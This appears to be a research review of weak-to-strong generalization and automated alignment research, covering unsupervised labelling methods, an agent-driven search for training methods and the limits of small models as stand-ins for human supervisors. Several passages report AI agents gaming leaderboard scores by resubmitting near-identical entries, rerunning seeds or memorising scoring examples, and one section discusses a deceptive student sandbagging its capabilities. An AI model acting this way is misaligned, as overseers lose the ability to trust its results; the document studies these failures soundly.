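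The algorithm can revise its earlier labels, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

They then fine-tuned the model on its own labels. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, after training on these labels, on reference labels, and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model.

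| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender from blog posts | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The reference labels are clean except those for the chatbot responses, which come from individual people. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the gender task, so the method brought out an ability that their labels could not have demonstrated.

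Wen and colleagues also used the method at a larger scale. They trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that its pretrained version had labelled, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model, trained on human labels, scored both assistants, so the unsupervised one had no obvious advantage.

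One possible explanation is that pretrained models tolerate noisy labels well, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. The researchers tested this by randomly corrupting correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. Prompting with the model's own labels worked substantially better than prompting with the corrupted ones. This complicates the idea that random errors are the least harmful kind. A model's own errors may harm its performance even less, because they fit how it already represents the task.

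These results are the clearest evidence that immature methods explain the gap. If naive fine-tuning on weak labels left a large gap for the same models on mathematics or truthfulness, missing information could not be the reason. People did provide some help by writing the task description and the rules about contradictions. The models may also have seen some of the public test data in pretraining, although this is unlikely for the data used to train the Claude assistant.

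#### Where coherence fails

The method finds whatever idea makes the labels most coherent to the model, which may not be the one its developers want. It failed this way on poems that the researchers judged by whether each one mentioned the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general account, treating debate, repeated self-labelling and ICM as ways to find answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. Its theory implies that this works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the correct answers well. The extra information therefore comes from the student's pretraining, and faults in that pretraining carry over to the answers.

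Canavan and colleagues tested several methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. They used a method related to ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples and uses the results as its next prompt. They added distracting features and varied the balance between classes. Imbalance is a realistic difficulty, because someone looking for malicious code will usually have mostly harmless code. They also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, to see whether the methods would be less confident about statements that have no agreed answer.

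No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several unsupervised predictors helped only partly, as did adding clean labels from an easier task. The strong results from Wen and colleagues therefore apply most safely to tasks with a salient concept, a reasonable balance of answers and questions the model can answer.

### Why many variants fail

EleutherAI tried many variants on the same 21 datasets and reported the failures, which helps balance these successes. Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.079, which is somewhat stronger than the t-test result but still weak evidence.

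In one variant, the student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the student was trained on the new labels. This cycle ran twice. Another variant trained the student only on questions where its predictions were uncertain. Two others first used the weak labels to fit simple classifiers to the strong model's activations. One then trained the student on the classifiers' predictions, and the other removed the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with those predictions.

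The models' modest size and the choice of baseline both weaken the negative result. Except in the comparison of loss functions, the students already trained with the confidence loss, so the other variants had to improve on that.

EleutherAI's filters learned only from weak labels and didn't help consistently, whereas the trust functions learned from clean labels and usually helped. This suggests that much of the trust functions' benefit may come from the clean labels, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the models, tasks and supervisor activations also differed.

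Burns and colleagues tried stronger regularisation, losses designed for noisy labels, averaging the student's weights over training, and rewarding consistent answers to rephrased questions. None of these methods improved much on naive fine-tuning, though the researchers did not tune them carefully.

Somerstep and colleagues trace the lasting error of label refinement to one step, in which the strong model infers from weakly labelled examples which hidden concept to use. Imperfect examples sometimes lead it to the wrong concept. Suppose the correct mixture uses concept A for 80% of answers and concept B for 20%, and the model confuses them 10% of the time in either direction. The refined labels will use concept A for

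0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

or 74% of answers. More refined labels only measure that 74% more precisely. If the researchers knew the rate of confusion, they could work backwards from 74% to 80%. The alternative procedure that Somerstep and colleagues describe relies on deconvolution, the mathematical name for undoing this sort of mixing.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning when trained directly on weak models' answers. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on high-quality answers.

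With the same student and supervisor, the confidence loss raised PGR on SciQ and lowered it on BoolQ, and there was no obvious way to predict which would happen from the weak labels alone. EleutherAI concludes that anyone supervising a superhuman model would need a validation set whose labels are more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Even a method that trains without clean labels may need some to test whether it helps.

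## An automated search that raised recovery from 0.23 to 0.97

Most of the methods in the previous section came from small teams trying a few ideas each. If recovery is low mainly because researchers have put too little work into methods, a much larger effort on one problem should raise it. Wen and colleagues' April 2026 study is the most direct test of this. They kept the supervisor, the student and the data fixed and had AI agents search for better training methods.

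The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. The student had to judge which of two chatbot responses was better, a task much like the reward-modelling one on which Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The test set combined held-out comparisons from the training datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) with comparisons from two other benchmarks.

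Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: naive fine-tuning, fine-tuning on the supervisor's most confident labels, an unsupervised method based on the student's own answers before training, and a method that trains the student to write critiques for the supervisor. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each agent had its own workspace, code for the earlier methods and access to a forum where the agents shared results. The researchers removed the clean labels from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

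The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers. According to Anthropic, that run still reached almost three times the human baseline.

So 0.23 was not hard to beat. One of the agents' simpler methods scored 0.68. It trains the student for two passes on the half of the weak labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. The researchers' baselines had already included training on confident labels, so a small change to that method seems to have tripled the result. Either the earlier methods needed more tuning than two people could give them in a week, or part of the improvement came from picking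 the best of many scores.

### A direction inside the student

Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not for the method that reached 0.97.

The 0.93 method starts by training probes without labels, using a technique called contrast-consistent search. The student reads every pair of responses in both orders. If the first response is better in one order, the second should be better in the other. The method trains a probe on each layer of the student to find a direction in the activations that follows this rule, and keeps the layer where the probe fits best.

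Such a probe sorts the comparisons into two groups but doesn't show which group contains the cases where the first response is better. The method chooses the option that matches most of the weak labels, so even a rather poor supervisor can be enough to get this right.

The weak labels also determine how often each comparison appears in the training data. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the comparison's weight is the higher of their confidence levels. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the weight is the lower confidence level multiplied by a small number ε. Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the supervisor's is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. The weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they don't, so the student sees the comparison about 13 times as often in the first case. The student then trains for one pass on data sampled this way, with the supervisor's soft labels as targets.

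The next stage uses no labels at all. The method makes a small random change to the student's trainable weights, tries both that change and its exact opposite on 200 unlabelled comparisons from the training set, and moves the weights towards whichever did better. For each comparison, the score is

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|,

where p₁ is the student's probability that the first response is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the responses swap places. The first factor is high if the two answers are consistent and the second is high if the student is confident. With p₁ at 0.9 and p₂ at 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A student that simply favours whichever response comes first might give 0.9 both times and would score only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

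Finally, the method repeats the whole procedure with 16 random seeds, discards the most extreme predictions for each comparison and averages the rest.

Like the search for coherent labels in the previous section, this method relies mostly on the student's own judgment, and it shares that approach's weakness. A student that always preferred the longer response would pass the swap test perfectly. The only protection is the weak labels, which would have to mark the shorter response as better often enough to lower the weight of the misleading comparisons. Labels from a supervisor that also preferred longer responses would not provide that protection.

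### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

The method that scored 0.78 corrects the weak labels one at a time. It first has the untrained student pick the better of two responses, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders, so three prompts give six answers. The average of these answers shows which response the student favors, and their spread shows how consistently it does so.

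The method then models the supervisor's mistakes by estimating how likely the supervisor is to choose the first response when it is better and when the second is better. Both probabilities vary across comparisons, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the student's lean and stability, and whether the supervisor and student agree. The method fits this error model without clean labels, by finding the settings that make the observed weak labels most probable.

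Bayes's rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the student gives response A a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor prefers B. On comparisons like this one, the error model estimates that the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The corrected probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

so the new label favours A and overrules the supervisor. Had the supervisor been reliable on such comparisons, picking B only 10% of the time when A is better and 90% when B is, the result would have been 0.21, and B would have stood.

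Training on the corrected labels makes the student's predictions more accurate. The method then uses these new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors, corrects the labels again and repeats the cycle once more.

The correction depends on the student's initial prediction. If the student had given A a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.7, the corrected probability would have been 0.42, and the weak label would have stayed. A student whose initial probabilities are close to 0.5 can correct very few weak labels, which became important when the researchers tried the method on a much larger model.

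### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues had kept two other tasks out of the search. The student judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct in one task, and whether a program is correct in the other. They applied two of the agents' methods to these tasks with the same pair of models, adjusting numerical settings but not adding or removing components.

The best method from the chat task had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method relying heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

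The mathematics result is the best evidence that the search found more than quirks of the chat data, since a trick that worked only on chat comparisons would have failed on mathematics. Recovery on code was lower, at 0.47, but still about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved. Both tests also included harder or differently sourced questions, but Wen and colleagues found that methods relying on accidental patterns in the mathematics and code datasets did well on those too, so they are a weaker safeguard than they seem.

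The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful chat responses. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts of the trial disagree about which method it tested. The research post says it was the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, and calls it one of the top-performing ideas. The news summary says it was the agents' most effective method, which would be the one that reached 0.97. The post is probably right, because it is more specific and describes how the method failed. If so, nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method at production scale, and the disappointing trial is only weak evidence against it.

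Wen and colleagues trace the failure to Claude's initial judgments, which favored one response over the other too weakly to correct many labels. They suspect "an elicitation failure on our part rather than a fundamental limitation." They had asked Claude only for a single-token answer, A or B. Claude might have shown clearer preferences if they had let it reason before answering, or compared the probabilities it gives to longer pieces of text.

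A less favourable interpretation is that the agents fitted their methods to one dataset and one pair of models. Wen and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the setting where they arose. The two interpretations overlap, because a method that needs a confident student has in effect been fitted to settings where the student is confident. Repeating the production trial with better prompts would help distinguish them. If Claude's preferences became clear and the method still added nothing, weak elicitation could not be the explanation.

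A later study suggests that methods found by automated search generalize better when the search targets several benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. For each problem, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalize. These agents were not working on weak supervision, but the earlier search also relied on a single task.

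### When a test set becomes a validation set

The server calculated every score from the clean test labels. The agents could not see those labels, but they could use the scores to decide which ideas to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data that researchers use to choose between models during development. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the student with the best test score and used it to train the next student.

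Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this is worse than it may seem. A test gives a valid estimate of a model's accuracy if the model is independent of the test questions. If a team lists its methods in advance, tests them all and reports the best score, that score is too high, but a standard correction can account for the number of methods. The correction fails once the team uses earlier scores to choose later methods, because each score reveals a little about those particular questions and the next method may exploit that information, even if nobody intends it.

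The potential error grows much faster when each method can depend on earlier scores. For a test with n questions and k methods, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives an upper limit on the error proportional to √(k / n) in this case, compared with √(log k / n) when the methods are chosen in advance. Going from 100 methods to 400 doubles the first limit and raises the second by about 14%.

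Tests with only two possible answers are the most vulnerable to errors from repeated submissions. Feldman and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed to produce a given error grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. All three tasks in the automated search had two possible answers.

Ordinary research rarely comes close to these worst cases. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 categories, and inflated accuracy by only about 3% with 5,000 submissions. They also note that the best ImageNet models had held up rather well on newly collected images, despite years of repeated testing.

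Evidence from research agents is also reassuring. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had agents compete in 30 past data-science competitions. They scored every attempt on one set of labels hidden from the agents, kept a second set for choosing the final entry, and used the competition's own separate test for the final result. Agents that scored their own work stopped improving, averaging about the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. With the hidden scoring, they rose from the 72nd to the 76th over the same period. Choosing the final entry on the labels already used to score every attempt gave almost the same result as choosing it on the second set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent, noisy scoring caused most of the decline that earlier researchers attributed to overfitting, though they expect that real overfitting could still appear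 with more computing power.

The weak-to-strong search also used hidden labels and a fixed scoring server, so it had some of the same protection. But it did not have a final set of chat comparisons that played no part in the search.

Luck could have contributed to the rise. With a 20-point gap and one-point errors, as in the earlier example of fifty methods, picking the luckiest of 1,000 equally good methods would add about 3.2 points, or 0.16 to PGR. Going from 0.23 to 0.97 would take nearly 15 points. Luck would matter more if the gap were small, and Wen and colleagues do not report the accuracies behind their PGRs. But they describe the gap as substantial, so picking the luckiest method is unlikely to explain most of the rise, though it could easily explain the difference between 0.97 and 0.93.

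Some agents gamed the scoring in other ways, and Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries. Limiting submissions would not have been an easy fix, because Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed this behaviour only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

### Agents that chase noise

Repeated scoring can waste much of a search even when it does little harm to the final result. In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact examined three projects in which small groups of Claude agents submitted work to a shared leaderboard. In the first, the top score climbed steadily and the researcher in charge thought the project had gone well. But one agent had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise, and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to try to get a high score by chance.

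In another project, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy, and all of them ended up resubmitting the same text to try for a better grade. When the researchers asked for better science, the agents still prioritized the score.

The remaining project went best. Its metric was faulty and reached its maximum almost immediately. Since the agents could no longer improve their leaderboard scores, they devised harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The same thing happened when the team reran the project.

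Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a larger scale. They checked 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39, including 26 attempts to get a luckier score by rerunning the same method. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, so this had little effect on the results.

Clearer instructions can help stop coding agents from memorising the examples used to score them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents did this, which appeared to give it a decisive lead. A new paragraph in the instructions about a held-out test stopped the memorising, and the lead disappeared.

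### What 0.97 refutes

The result shows that these weak labels and this student could support a PGR well above 0.2. Even if repeated testing inflated the score considerably, the earlier methods caused most of the shortfall. The result also counts against the view that preference judgments are inherently resistant to weak supervision, which the original reward-modelling results might have suggested.

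The search does not show that a supervisor without clean labels could have found the method. The final student was not trained on clean labels, but the agents used them at every step to decide which ideas to pursue. Someone supervising a superhuman system could not run this search on the task they care about, because calculating PGR requires the correct answers. They would have to search on tasks with known answers, then apply the best method to the task they care about and hope it still worked.

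For that supervisor, the transfer tests are more informative than the PGR of 0.97. A PGR of 0.94 on mathematics is very encouraging, but the same method recovered less than half the gap on code, and another of the agents' methods produced no measurable improvement in a production model.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise a related concern about using AI agents for alignment research. They cite the search as an early example of agents optimising an alignment metric, where people still have to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the score. That judgment was difficult here even though PGR is an unusually clean metric.

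An independent replication would help, particularly one that used a new pair of models and scored the winning method once on fresh chat comparisons. Anthropic has released the code and datasets, but no other team appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the 0.97 result by early December 2026.

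## How well a weak model stands in for a human supervisor

The automated search measured how well a model with half a billion parameters can supervise one with four billion. The supervisors of superhuman AI will be people, and Anthropic presents the small model as a stand-in for them, as the original experiment did. Burns and colleagues say their setup removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the future problem, but that others remain. Some of the remaining differences make recovery in the laboratory higher than human supervisors could expect, and others make it lower.

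### Predicting the supervisor's mistakes

A model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice predicting what people will say. A future student could therefore fit human labels by predicting the labeller's answers, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues call this imitation saliency. Today's students face a milder version because they were not pretrained to predict the answers of small language models. They even seem to be bad at imitating their supervisors, since larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' errors than smaller students did.

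If so, measured recovery is too high. The rise in PGR with student size on the language tasks would also be less encouraging than it looks, because it might partly reflect large students' difficulty in modelling small supervisors, which they may not have with human supervisors.

The only direct test is the extreme one, in which every question ended with the supervisor's verdict. Naive fine-tuning then recovered almost none of the gap. The confidence loss had recovered about 80% of the gap on the original tasks, but here its average PGR fell to 0.046, though it still generalized on several tasks. So the best method for the language tasks also depended on the supervisor being hard to copy. A real student would have to infer a person's verdict instead of reading it in the question, so the effect should be smaller, but nobody has measured by how much.

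Copying a weaker system can be hard, however. A LessWrong essay on weak-to-strong generalization compares it to emulating an old video-game console, which takes much more computing power than the console had. By the same reasoning, predicting exactly which questions a tired labeller will get wrong may be harder than answering them correctly. This argument works well for slips but is much weaker for shared biases, because a model can learn that people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them without simulating anyone in detail.

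A commenter on the Alignment Forum suggested that progress might not be smooth. If a teacher makes systematic mistakes and relies on the student's own inclinations to correct them, a student that gets better at learning the teacher's habits will do worse. It might improve again once it could also predict how far the teacher would want to be corrected. Results from students at one level of ability would then be a poor guide to how students at the next level will perform.

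### Answers the student has already read

Most of the language tasks cover subjects that people have written about at length. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form. They call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may never have been written down by a person. The model might have acquired it through reinforcement learning, from rewards for its own attempts. Such knowledge could be harder to bring out, in which case leakage also makes measured recovery too high.

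One reader objected on LessWrong that leakage seemed to explain much of the result. If a prompt with five examples can bring out most of a large model's ability at a task, the weak supervisor may only be retrieving answers already in the model. Burns and colleagues largely accept this description. They conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text to which the model assigns high probability, but they did not test this.

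The AlexNet experiment tested whether a student can generalize without having seen the answers before. Its two students had learned from images without category labels. The researchers froze both networks and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 images. The students still recovered about half of the performance gap, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require a student that has already seen the labels.

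This is good evidence against the claim that leakage explains everything, but it addresses the worry about superhuman knowledge less well. Object categories are visible in the images, and a network that groups similar images together has already learned much of what it needs to tell a teapot from a terrier. The frozen features may also have limited how many of AlexNet's errors the students copied. A linear classifier can copy only the errors that those features make easy to express, whereas full fine-tuning would have allowed more copying.

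Chess is an intermediate case. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models had read plenty of strong human play. But the correct answer to a puzzle is the best move, which is not always the move that a player made. PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as students grew, as one would expect if leakage had helped on the language tasks. But chess also differs from those tasks in other ways. For example, the student has to write out a move instead of choosing between yes and no.

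The checkpoint experiments by Yao and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Their students could beat their supervisors only after a certain amount of pretraining, but more pretraining brings both better representations and more exposure to human answers. A cleaner experiment would give labels from a weaker player to a student that had learned some skill entirely by reinforcement learning, with no human examples, but nobody appears to have published one.

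### Where people and small models go wrong

A small model and a person may be equally accurate and still fail on different questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, provide indirect evidence that they do. They took the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and estimated how difficult every question was for models. They used a formula from educational testing:

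P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance on one that is two units easier.

They then compared β with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for the length of the answer on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with β at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH. These measures are rough, and none records which questions people get wrong. Even so, a small model's mistakes are probably a poor guide to the mistakes a person would make.

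Differences between human errors and a small model's errors could raise or lower recovery. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from supervisors whose predictions were less like their own. If human errors are less like the student's than a small model's errors are, recovery could be higher with human supervisors than in experiments with small models. But it could be lower if the people all share a bias, because the same mistake would recur in the student's labels, and the student may already have learned it in pretraining.

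Researchers have deliberately added systematic errors to labels, for instance by flipping the labels of the longest questions, and student models learned these errors quickly. Canavan and colleagues instead added misleading features to the questions. They tried adding a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, adding punctuation to the solution, and changing its tense. Performance dropped most for the features most salient to the model.

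The researchers found a similar problem with comments from a news site. Most methods detected toxicity well when prompted for it, but did badly when prompted for some other feature and toxicity was merely present. For some unsupervised methods, the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true". A human supervisor would have to do this with imperfect labels, so these results, if anything, overstate how well the methods work.

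These experiments suggest that a weak supervisor's labels would have to overcome the student's preference for the misleading feature, but they did not use a weak supervisor and so give no PGR. A supervisor who is not misled by the feature could steer the student away from it, but one who shares the preference would strengthen it.

The usual experiment is also unrealistic because the weak supervisor labels questions from the same dataset it learned from. People judging superhuman work would face material unlike anything they had learned from, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* notes that even experts become less reliable on unfamiliar data. When weak supervisors labeled unfamiliar data, the students trained on those labels often performed worse than the supervisors. The paper's remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several weak supervisors and learns during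 training how much weight to give each one. It usually gives the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that is. This helps only if at least one supervisor handles the new data well, and human supervisors might all handle it badly.

Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, to check that the results are similar to those with small models as supervisors. Nobody appears to have published a full version of this experiment, with human non-experts as supervisors, a strong student and a ceiling to compare the student with.

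Research on ordinary human feedback is the nearest substitute, and Canavan and colleagues cite two discouraging findings from it. Fine-tuning on erroneous human labels can leave a model worse than it was after pretraining, and RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Neither finding is a measurement of PGR, but both are what one would expect if students learn their supervisors' weaknesses.

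### Supervisors who can explain, ask and decline

The small model has to label every question, using only the question itself. People have more options, and this makes measured recovery too low.

Human supervisors can explain what they want. A commenter on the Alignment Forum imagined a person choosing between two actions they can't understand. The person would in effect be choosing at random and, on noticing this, would surely stop and try something else. The commenter thought it would be better to tell the model in plain words to do a good job and not hurt anyone. Developers could first train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can check. The commenter expected the model to keep following instructions on harder tasks, because the simplest rule it could learn is to do what the instruction says.

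That is plausible, but it assumes that good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, which is what most needs testing. Instructions also don't always bring out what a model knows, as the failed prompts for the Llama 3 models showed.

Another proposal in the same discussion is that the student ask questions. It would make two predictions about each example, one of what the supervisor will say and one of what is true. When several explanations fit the supervisor's answers so far, the student would devise a new example for which those explanations imply different answers and ask about it. For instance, it might notice that flattery raises its ratings, guess that flattery doesn't make an answer better, and check this with the people supervising it. Fixed labels can't provide this information. The method fails if the supervisor can't answer the new question, and nobody has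 measured how often that would happen.

People can also decline to answer, which would help because even experts are often wrong on specialised questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* cites physics problems that people with a PhD, or studying for one, get wrong up to 40% of the time. Student models have often done much better after researchers removed the least trustworthy weak labels, which is similar to letting the supervisor skip questions. Lang and colleagues also withheld some labels from the student, and report that their classifier for deciding which questions the student can answer on its own also works at other levels of difficulty.

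### Correct labels on easy questions and none on hard ones

In a different kind of experiment, the supervisor labels only easy questions. The labels are correct, but they don't cover the hard questions that matter. When a model trained on them also answers hard questions well, researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers this setup as a rival to the original analogy, in which a weak model labels hard questions unreliably. People could instead label easy questions reliably and leave the hard ones to the model.

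The early results were very good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, for example, reported recovering 70% to 100% of the performance gap. The paper's main model, Llama 2 70B, often needed only ten easy examples in a prompt. Ten questions are too few to teach college physics, so the examples must have brought out knowledge the model already had. The researchers also tried trivially simple questions in the right format. Performance depended on how hard the example questions were, so the model was not merely learning the format.

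Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college-level science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and still 57% with third-grade ones. In another test, the researchers assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data then gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. It may therefore be better to have people label questions they understand than to have them guess at harder ones.

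These figures take the untrained student's score as zero. Leakage may have inflated them too, since the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

Sun and colleagues used easy data to train judges as well as problem solvers. They divided MATH into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). A model with seven billion parameters solved 30.0% of all test problems after fine-tuning on easy solutions, compared with 31.4% after fine-tuning on solutions at every level. The same model solved 14.2% when prompted with easy examples, so fine-tuning on easy solutions recovered 92% of the gap. A larger model recovered 79%. Both recovery figures are this report's own calculations, and they cover easy and hard test problems together. Sun and colleagues avoid such measures because models trained only on easy problems sometimes did better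 than those trained on all levels.

They next trained reward models to check each step of a solution, using labels for easy problems only, and used these reward models to guide reinforcement learning. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, one point above the previous best result for a model trained on problems of every difficulty level. Most of this gain was on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. The published percentages imply that the model solved 42 of about 262 hard problems, up from 39.

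The reward models were more useful for choosing between finished solutions. When a model generated many answers and took a vote, weighting the votes by the reward model's scores helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. On a coding benchmark, the researchers trained a reward model only on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 attempts. With this selection, the larger model completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 3.3%, and 3 out of 100 competition problems, up from 0. This supports the researchers' suggestion that judging generalizes from easy to hard better than solving does, at least for tasks where a solution is easier to check than to find.

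#### Later and less favourable results

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, and it sometimes made the models worse.

The two studies test different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The hard questions in the later study are hard for language models, so a model may fail them because it lacks the ability, and labels on easy questions wouldn't help with that. A supervisor of superhuman AI is more concerned with questions that are hard for people but that the model can answer. The earlier study, which mostly used human measures of difficulty, is closer to that case. The models in the later study had also already been trained to follow instructions, which may have left less ability to bring out,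 and some of the training sets were tiny. One benchmark had only 1,170 questions, or 117 in each group.

Training on easy chess puzzles also helped less after a large jump in difficulty, as measured by ratings that reflect how well people do on each puzzle. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but not on those above 2000. Canavan and colleagues found that correct labels on easy examples did not reliably protect a model from misleading features. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to mathematics problems. The probe could not learn from those statements how to treat a remark that someone agrees with the answer.

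*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proposes a mechanism that could explain when weak-to-strong generalization succeeds. Some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, and the important ones contain both. Suppose a program crashes because of a subtle design fault. The weak supervisor detects the crash and labels the program bad. The strong student detects both the crash and the fault, learns that the fault is a bad sign, and can then reject a program that has the fault but has not crashed yet. The paper finds that weak-to-strong generalization tracks the share of examples that contain both patterns.

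Both analogies therefore hold only if what people can judge is related to what they can't. If the dangerous faults in superhuman work never appear alongside anything a person would notice, clean labels on easy cases won't teach the student to look for them. Recovery on school science, where easy and hard questions have much in common, would then overestimate recovery on superhuman work.

### A student that holds back

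Both designs also assume that the student tries to answer well once training has shown it the task, but a deceptive student might not. The commenter who favoured plain instructions made an exception for this case, where they thought every technique under discussion would be equally useless.

A strong model that held back would distort PGR, because the ceiling is its score after training on clean labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. If the strong model could have scored 90%, the student has recovered only a third of the true gap. When researchers trained models to hide capabilities behind a password, fine-tuning was the best way to get them back. But those models hid only what they had been trained to hide, and had no incentive to resist fine-tuning.

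### Tasks on which models outdo people

In the experiments so far, people already had the answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* says its results may not cover unsolved scientific questions. Sun and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, as their example of hard problems without labels.

Research mathematics now offers work that the available supervisors couldn't produce, along with a way to check whether it is right. This combination was missing in 2023. Researchers could collect sound and subtly flawed proofs written by AI and ask mathematics students to judge them without help. They could then train a strong model on those judgments and score it against a computer proof checker. The supervisors would be real people, and the model would know things they don't. No weak-to-strong study appears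 to have done this by early December 2026.

Such an experiment would replace guesses about human errors with measurements, though it would still leave out tasks without a checker, such as judging whether a research plan is wise. It could also let the judges skip proofs, ask questions or use tools, and show how much difference each makes.

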